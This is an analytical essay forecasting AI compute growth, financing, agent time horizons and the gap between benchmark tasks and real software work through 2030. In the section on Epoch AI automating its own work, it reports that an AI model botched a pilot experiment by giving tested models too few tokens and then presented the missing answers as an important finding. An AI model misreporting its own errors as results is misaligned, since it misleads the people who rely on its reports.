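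### What Epoch AI projected in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, came out in September 2025 and mostly extends existing trends. It estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010 and projects a similar pace until 2030. Training the largest models would then take about 10^29 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025.

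That target is less demanding than it seems. The largest known training run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Reaching 10^29 would require a 200-fold increase, or slightly less than threefold growth a year for five years.

Epoch AI looked at four possible limits and worried most about money. A cluster of chips able to train such a model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Training costs had been growing 2.5-fold a year, but the revenues of AI companies had been growing about threefold, and on that trend would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI judged that existing spending plans already covered growth until 2028. It feared that AI might then stop improving enough to justify the next round of investment.

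Supplying enough electricity looked difficult but manageable. The largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than almost any single power plant produces. Companies can spread a run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and build their own gas plants or solar farms with batteries. But Epoch AI acknowledged that runs above a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030.

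Chips were less of a constraint at first, because even the largest training runs used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. Runs can therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips, but only for a while. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow 2.3-fold a year. If runs stayed the same length and grew fourfold a year, the largest would need 40% of all capacity after five years. At fivefold growth, it would need about 120%. The stock has since grown faster, roughly tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If it kept tripling each year, the largest run would need only 11% of capacity after five years at fourfold growth, or 32% at fivefold growth.

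Longer training runs can't make up for a shortage of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training, and calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. If the trend continues, companies would reach that length around 2027. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the leading runs had already settled at about two months. Both suggest that longer runs will stop adding to compute growth before 2030.

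The last limit was data. Companies could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2027, but images, video and audio might expand the stock tenfold. Models can also generate training material. DeepSeek's R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems with checkable answers and produced trillions of tokens of its own while learning to solve them. This works best where a program can check the answer, so a shortage of human data should hurt software agents less than most other uses of AI.

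### Can the builders keep paying?

By late 2026, companies had promised far more money than Epoch AI's projection required. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026) divides Bloomberg's total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases.

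These sums include some 30-year leases at Meta, as well as consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, so annual capital spending is a better guide to how many chips will arrive over the next few years. For the largest builders, it is expected to rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

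This spending has outgrown the cash that the companies' businesses bring in. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, and calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) would have turned negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta around the third quarter of 2027. Free cash flow at both companies had already turned negative by the end of October 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow had fallen from $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

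A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. All five companies were profitable when Epoch AI did its analysis, but they now have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing their spending. The table shows what different rates of spending growth would mean, assuming that chips' computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold each year and that chips keep the same share of spending.

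| Capital spending | Growth in spending | Growth in chip capacity bought each year |
|---|---|---|
| continues its recent trend | 70% | 2.5 times |
| grows only as fast as operating cash flow | 23% | 1.8 times |
| stays flat | 0% | 1.5 times |

The first row matches the growth that Epoch AI has measured in chip sales since 2024. The last row is close to analysts' consensus forecast, shown by Vanguard, that spending will stay almost flat from 2027 to 2030, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year. But that forecast deserves little trust, because analysts have badly underestimated spending only months ahead. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

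Borrowing has been easier than one would expect from the cash flow figures. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors put up $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' compute.

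The evidence supports that conclusion for the next year or two, but the lenders took little risk on Anthropic itself. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors charged up to 5.75% interest on most of that part and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. Google backs the rent on the data centres. Much larger deals would need much larger guarantees, and Google's parent is already spending more cash than it earns.

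*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) argues that leases, joint ventures and private loans let companies across the industry build more, but also increase debt and make it harder to see who would bear the losses. It estimates that a gigawatt campus costs $41 billion and that the planned US projects would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the American canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecoms booms took.

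The money ultimately has to come from people who pay for AI. Epoch AI's projection relied on revenue tripling each year, and so far revenue has grown faster than that. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). That total may be too high, since later reports cut a widely quoted September figure for OpenAI from $70 billion to $50 billion.

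Growth then slowed in the autumn. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter is still almost fivefold a year, so Anthropic's slowdown does not threaten the projection yet. OpenAI's losses are more of a concern, because lenders have to believe it can eventually pay for the capacity it has ordered.

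### Sites, power and voters

OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026.

Local opposition makes that harder. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. *AI in 2030* named tight regulation as a possible reason for a slowdown, but it discussed power mostly as an engineering problem. The votes affect particular towns and counties, and companies can build elsewhere. Anthropic's five sites already belong to several developers, so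 work on them can go ahead in parallel. If the opposition spreads, though, finding a site will take longer, and sites that already have permits and power connections will cost more.

### Will growth last until 2030 or slow around 2028?

Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides. In the same month as *AI in 2030*, it published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho. They argue that investors won't commit trillions of dollars at once but will pay for one expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next, and that each expansion takes longer than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory, which would be necessary at around $300 billion of compute, takes four or five.

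Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to these lead times. If the trend up to 2025 continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would push that back to about 2035.

So far the leading companies have grown faster than this argument implies. Edelman and Ho assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts the company's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. They also expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, whereas Epoch AI now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023) by January 2028. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million. If nothing bigger opens before Hyperion, the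 capacity of the largest data centre will have been doubling about every 11 months over that period. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a doubling time of seven months since August 2024, so growth at the largest sites may still be slowing.

A stronger reason to expect a slowdown is that the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected about the same growth in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would become about 80% by the end of 2030. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in the first half of 2029.

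After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of current world output. Josh You, who wrote this analysis for Epoch AI, thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because chips would keep improving and companies would add to their stock of chips even if spending stayed flat.

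*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches a similar date from limits on funding and data. It argues that spending can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Training compute would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. The essay also suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, which would leave less to gain from it once ordinary training slows.

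Computing power will probably keep growing fast through 2027, because companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centers. The case for a slowdown is stronger for 2029 and 2030, because growth would slow unless AI transforms the economy within about three years. Revenue growth in 2026 makes that transformation less far-fetched than when Epoch AI made its projection, but an increase from $30 billion to $100 billion is still far from enough to support trillions of dollars of annual investment.

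Epoch AI's figure for 2030 would hold even if growth in compute slowed in 2028. If the compute used in the largest training run quadrupled each year from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 and then doubled each year, it would still pass 10^29 FLOP in 2030. But time horizons could be growing much more slowly by then, because their growth seems to depend on how fast compute grows rather than on its total amount.

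### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this dependence from a short economic model. Their starting point is that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms that are twice as good have the same effect as twice the compute:

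horizon = F(algorithmic quality × training compute)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic quality)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates in this model are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year is twice as fast as twofold growth, because multiplying by four means doubling twice.

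The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of research, with compute for experiments as the only input:

yearly gain in algorithmic quality ∝ quality^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by quality gives its growth rate:

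growth of algorithmic quality ∝ (experimental compute)^λ / quality^β

When experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles down. If algorithms improve too quickly, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the opposite happens. In the long run the top and bottom grow at the same rate, which means

growth of algorithmic quality = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

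At the recent pace of compute growth, the model gets halfway to this steady state within months. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, they both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

It remains uncertain whether γ stays the same as models get larger. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which in this equation is possible only if γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the exponential growth rate of compute halves that of horizons. If a company went from quadrupling its research compute each year to doubling it, its time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Slower compute growth has this effect because it limits both the size of the final training run and the experiments that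 lead to better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With fourfold growth in research compute, these values give a doubling time of 6.8 months, which fits the long-run trend reasonably well. They also mean that doubling the horizon with unchanged algorithms takes 4.6 times as much training compute. Fogelson and colleagues had calculated 90 times as much, based on how training compute reduces the general error rate of language models. Bigger models evidently gain much more on long tasks than that calculation implies.

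Compute and horizons could both have grown steadily even if something else drove horizons, as long as it also grew steadily over the same years. The number of researchers is one candidate. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, and when Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They assume that AI does no research itself, although Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute might not stop AI from speeding up its own development.

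### Testing the link on real models

A better test is to vary compute while keeping the algorithms the same. Whitfill and colleagues did this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes of model trained by nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

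METR's tasks were run directly only on the Llama models, and less carefully than usual. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the other models' horizons from scores on other tests. They then fitted one shared slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906), a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

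But the points level off for the largest models, which do worse than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same amount of text, when training the largest on more would have made better use of its compute. After adjusting for this with a standard formula, Whitfill and colleagues got an R² of 0.949. A curve fits better still, with an R² of 0.972.

The bend matters for forecasts because, if γ falls as compute grows, each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues found that, if compute growth slows as they assume, a falling γ would delay the first one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. They don't regard their evidence as decisive, and it comes from only two model families that predate the spread of reasoning models, a thin basis for predicting agents in 2030. The test does show that a larger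 model trained in the same way has a considerably longer horizon, which the historical trend alone could not establish.

### The forecast and what has changed

To forecast with the model, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plan through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On this basis, OpenAI's research compute grows at about its past pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

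| Milestone | If compute had kept its past pace | On OpenAI's 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| one-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| one-month tasks at 80% reliability | simple trend | 7 years later than the simple trend |

The delay is longer at 80% because agents reach that success rate later, so more of the progress comes after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizon, which puts it 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. If each doubling takes 14 months instead of seven, those extra doublings add 14 to 18 months to the delay.

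The 2033 forecast is now out of date. Whitfill and colleagues started from 2025, when the best models had horizons of a few hours at most. METR measured a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, and a working month of 167 hours is only 2.6 doublings further. Even if the doubling time had risen to 14 months straight away, agents would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2029. This estimate applies to METR's tasks with checkable answers, and the task suite has changed since the forecast, but neither seems likely to explain a gap of more than three years.

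OpenAI has also changed its plans, and by April 2026 it projected $121 billion in compute spending by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If that figure covers 2028 alone, spending would grow about 56% a year from the $50 billion of 2026. With better chips, compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, compared with fourfold recently. The slowdown in the original forecast would therefore still happen, from a higher level and perhaps earlier. OpenAI is also a less complete guide to the industry than it was. Anthropic's compute spending was only $433 million in 2023 but is now growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

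A more serious problem for the model is that time horizons grew faster in 2026 without a matching increase in compute growth. If horizons double every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year, strict proportionality would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's was probably growing about sixfold, if its spending quadrupled and its chips improved at the usual rate, but that would shorten the doubling time only to 5.4 months.

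A comparison between companies supports the same conclusion. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's tasks at the end of the year. How a company uses its compute clearly matters a great deal. The shift towards reinforcement learning may have increased horizons more per unit of compute than earlier training did, and AI that helps with research may have made each experiment more productive. In the model's terms, γ or λ/β has probably risen, though the forecast assumed neither would.

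This weakens the prediction that horizons and compute grow in a fixed ratio, but not the broader claim that slower compute growth would slow the growth of horizons. The effect of a slowdown depends on whether the gains of 2026 last. The middle column below uses the ratio that held until 2025, and the right-hand column assumes that horizons keep growing faster relative to compute, as they did in 2026.

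| Growth of research compute per year | Doubling time at the old ratio | Doubling time at the 2026 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5 times | 10.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 24 months | 12.3 months |

If the 2026 ratio holds, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would only slow horizon growth to roughly its long-run pace. If the gains turn out to be temporary, the same cut would produce the slowest horizon growth in METR's data. Under OpenAI's later spending plan, compute would grow 2.3-fold a year, and horizons would double in about six months at the 2026 ratio or in nearly a year at the old one.

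## Does progress on test tasks carry over to real software work?

METR's doubling times are for tasks that a program can score, but most software jobs include work that can't be scored this way. If agents' lag on that work stays constant, employers will benefit from each advance later than METR's chart suggests. If the lag is growing, the chart overstates how fast agents are improving at real jobs, which would matter much more for a forecast to 2030.

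### Why test tasks are easier than jobs

METR supplies everything needed for a task, defines success and scores the result with a program. Ordinary software work is rarely set up this way. A developer who has to speed up a payment page may need to know why a former colleague wrote the code in an odd way, which customers rely on it working that way, and how much delay the company will tolerate. Often only colleagues know the answers, so the developer has to ask them. The developer also has to judge when the work is good enough.

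A lack of inside knowledge holds people back too, and probably held back METR's contractors when they repaired METR's own code. But automatic scoring favours agents over people. Companies use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that tests measure. Newsroom America notes that this training is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good, as when deciding what to research next.

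In the original time horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues rated the messiness of their tasks on 16 factors. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* lists several of them: irreversible mistakes, attempts that use up limited resources, events that may or may not result from one's own actions, and success that is hard to measure. Messiness hindered agents more than it hindered people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result.

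Those success rates date from early 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The rate of improvement is more useful for a forecast, and according to emptysqua.re it was similar on untidy and neat tasks. However, METR scored even its untidy tasks with a program, so agents may be improving more slowly at work that needs a human judge.

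### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on a review of 296 bug fixes by AI agents. The reviewers were four active maintainers from three open-source projects, the people who decide which changes to merge into a project's code. The fixes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

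Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%.

On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed. Some of the rejected fixes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug at all, so the tests had missed real failures as well as poor style.

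The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the code. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But the test was also easier than real work in some ways. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though a project would normally require them, and the fixes were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

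Larger changes may fare worse. In 2025, METR tried one agent on 18 real tasks from its study of how AI affects developers' speed. The human versions changed more than 500 lines on average. None of the four passing changes that METR reviewed was good enough to merge, though four is too few to give a reliable rate. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) also describes this trial.

The maintainer study also offers weak evidence that the gap was growing. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the scores from maintainers rose faster than the test scores.

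A gap in percentage points can also grow when the delay is constant. If maintainers' scores follow the same S-shaped path as test scores but one year later, the gap widens while test scores are climbing steeply and narrows as they approach 100%.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025 and had a horizon of two to three hours. Fourteen months later, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so maintainers may well accept more of the code that later models write. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests without being acceptable to maintainers, but it can't show how large that gap is for the agents of late 2026.

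### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

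Grades like these show the direction of progress but give no doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Few developers design AI tests for a living, but experienced ones spend much of their time on similar questions, such as what to build and how to tell whether it works. Nobody has measured whether agents are improving as quickly at answering these questions as they are at writing code.

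### What happens when agents get real assignments?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing real work. In November 2026 it estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. Writing serving code is closer to ordinary software engineering, and the code has to fit into a large existing system, which probably makes the task harder.

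These success rates are estimates. According to OpenAI in its September report, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and the rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably better defined than the rest, which would make the agents look better than they are. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

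Other features of the data make agents look worse. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong will usually step in, and the task then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have recovered. In METR's tests nobody steps in, so an agent can use the whole run to correct its mistakes.

Epoch AI tested AI models on a set of its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). People graded the results against the standards that human employees have to meet. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average.

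Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results had an employee submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could do two-thirds of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who understands the experiment has to find and fix such a mistake, and until they do, having the result is worse than having none.

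The models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks. They had also improved enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes the average score a poor measure of progress, because the remaining tasks are the ones that models still fail.

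*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest, which are named in the title. None met the employee standard. Outdated models therefore don't explain these failures, though they might explain those in the maintainer study. However, most of the work at a research organisation is not software engineering.

### Are extrapolated horizons 33 times too long?

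Naam argues that figures from inside AI companies should replace forecasts built on METR's chart. Naam compared the 80% horizons of agents on real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from the same models' test scores. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. When Naam instead used the best model available on September 1, the expected horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. These ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

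Mistakes in how METR timed people could not produce ratios this large. The biggest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered changes horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The expected horizons are more doubtful because Naam inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, so a model can score well on it because of mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. Inferring Astra's horizon from its overall score would therefore overestimate it. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have the same weakness. It led overall on the 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) but was bad at software engineering.

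METR's longest 50% horizon in November was 27 hours. 80% horizons are usually a quarter to a sixth as long, which implies 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% is four to six times as long as that, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are almost certainly too high. But 4.5 to 7 hours is still about 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 30 to 45 times Google's 9 minutes, so this objection doesn't undermine the ratios of 33 and 41.

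Another objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but real work includes them, and even a few can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The table applies METR's formula to a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on tasks that can be done.

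| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.8 hours | 86 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by a third and the 80% horizon by four-fifths. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The 50% horizon is therefore a much better basis for comparing test tasks with real work.

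OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times as long, a much smaller gap than Naam's 33 times. On OpenAI's real-world tasks, the 50% horizon is about 11 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. If one in eight of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that would be enough to explain the difference between these ratios. Without the impossible tasks, the agents' 50% horizon would be about three hours, still about a ninth of METR's figure.

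Much of the remaining gap may exist because METR measures a task by how long it takes a newcomer, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems. A task that takes such a researcher two to four hours could take a newcomer far longer. METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as its staff, and a factor in that range could account for the whole gap. But the range comes from a handful of repairs to one organisation's code, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. Either way, an employer who would otherwise give the task to an experienced employee gets less help than METR's chart suggests.

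Naam also considers the reply that Anthropic's agents might be far ahead of those at OpenAI and Google. Naam could not test this because Anthropic has published much less about its agents' success rates. A lead at Anthropic would mean the gap differs between companies, but it would not explain why OpenAI's models do worse on OpenAI's work than their test scores suggest.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also argues that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on test tasks, because the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

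OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks point the other way. On tasks of two to four hours, agents went from about 0.30 successes per failure in March to 0.85 in October, an increase of 2.9 times. METR's formula turns this into growth of the horizon:

successes per failure = (h / t)^β

growth of h = 2.9^(1/β)

In this formula, h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β is the steepness of the curve. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is 0.86, and the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 in seven months, doubling every four months. OpenAI's results fit a flatter curve, with β closer to 0.58, which implies a doubling time of 2.7 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. The calculation uses only two estimates, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but it provides no evidence that agents were improving more slowly on real work than on test tasks.

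Impossible tasks could reconcile this with Naam's finding. Suppose that between June and October the 50% horizon of the agent in the table rose from 10 hours to 21.6, while the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15%. Its measured 80% horizon would fall from 54 minutes to 52, even though the agent had improved. Some rise in the share of impossible tasks is plausible, because OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. As agents improve, people ask more of them, and some of the new requests will be badly specified or impossible for anyone to complete.

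Naam could still be right that agents are slow to become highly reliable. On METR's tasks, the 80% and 50% time horizons have grown at the same pace, but real work has sources of failure that those tasks lack, such as misunderstood requests and missing permissions. Four months of data is too little to distinguish a lasting slowdown in reliability gains from a change in what people ask for.

### Later milestones or a slower trend

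If the gap is constant, agents reach every milestone on real work after the same delay:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

The table gives this delay for the gap of 12 at 50% reliability and for Naam's ratios at 80%.

| Gap between test tasks and real work | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| 33 times | 18 months | 35 months |
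| 41 times | 19 months | 38 months |

Even a large gap therefore means a delay of only a year or two while horizons are growing fast. Widening the gap from 12-fold to 33-fold adds just five months at the November pace. If the trend slowed, the same gap would mean a longer delay, because each doubling needed to close it would take longer.

With a growing gap, the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the horizon on test tasks:

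1 / (doubling time on real work) = 1 / (doubling time on test tasks) − 1 / (doubling time of the gap)

| Gap doubles every | Real-work horizon doubles every | Time for it to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| never (constant gap) | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 5.1 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| 4 months | 36 months | 10 years |

A gap that doubled every four months would nearly cancel the progress on METR's tasks. That seems incompatible with OpenAI's success rate rising from 23% to 46% in seven months, unless the tasks became much easier. A gap that doubled every year is harder to rule out, because it would result in a doubling time of 5.1 months, which is not far from the 2.7 to 4 months that OpenAI's figures imply.

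For software tasks with a clear outcome, the evidence fits a roughly constant gap between test tasks and real work better than a growing one. Agents improved at similar rates on METR's neat and untidy tasks, and OpenAI's figures suggest about the same pace on real assignments. No one has measured a doubling time for work where people disagree about what counts as success. A forecast that applies METR's 3.6-month doubling time to whole jobs assumes that agents' judgement will improve as fast as their coding.

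## Could AI that does AI research speed the trend up?

AI companies use agents to write the code for their experiments, so current models help build the next ones. If better models make research faster, and faster research brings better models sooner, progress could speed up without extra chips or staff. Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which time horizons grow in proportion to compute, assumes that AI does no research and so excludes this loop. The superexponential curves that forecasters have fitted to time horizons could result from such a loop, but the curves don't show how it would work.

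### From faster researchers to faster progress

When AI speeds up some of a researcher's tasks, model development speeds up by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The week's work still takes 55% as long as before, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the next steps. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. If labour and experimental compute matter equally,

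pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

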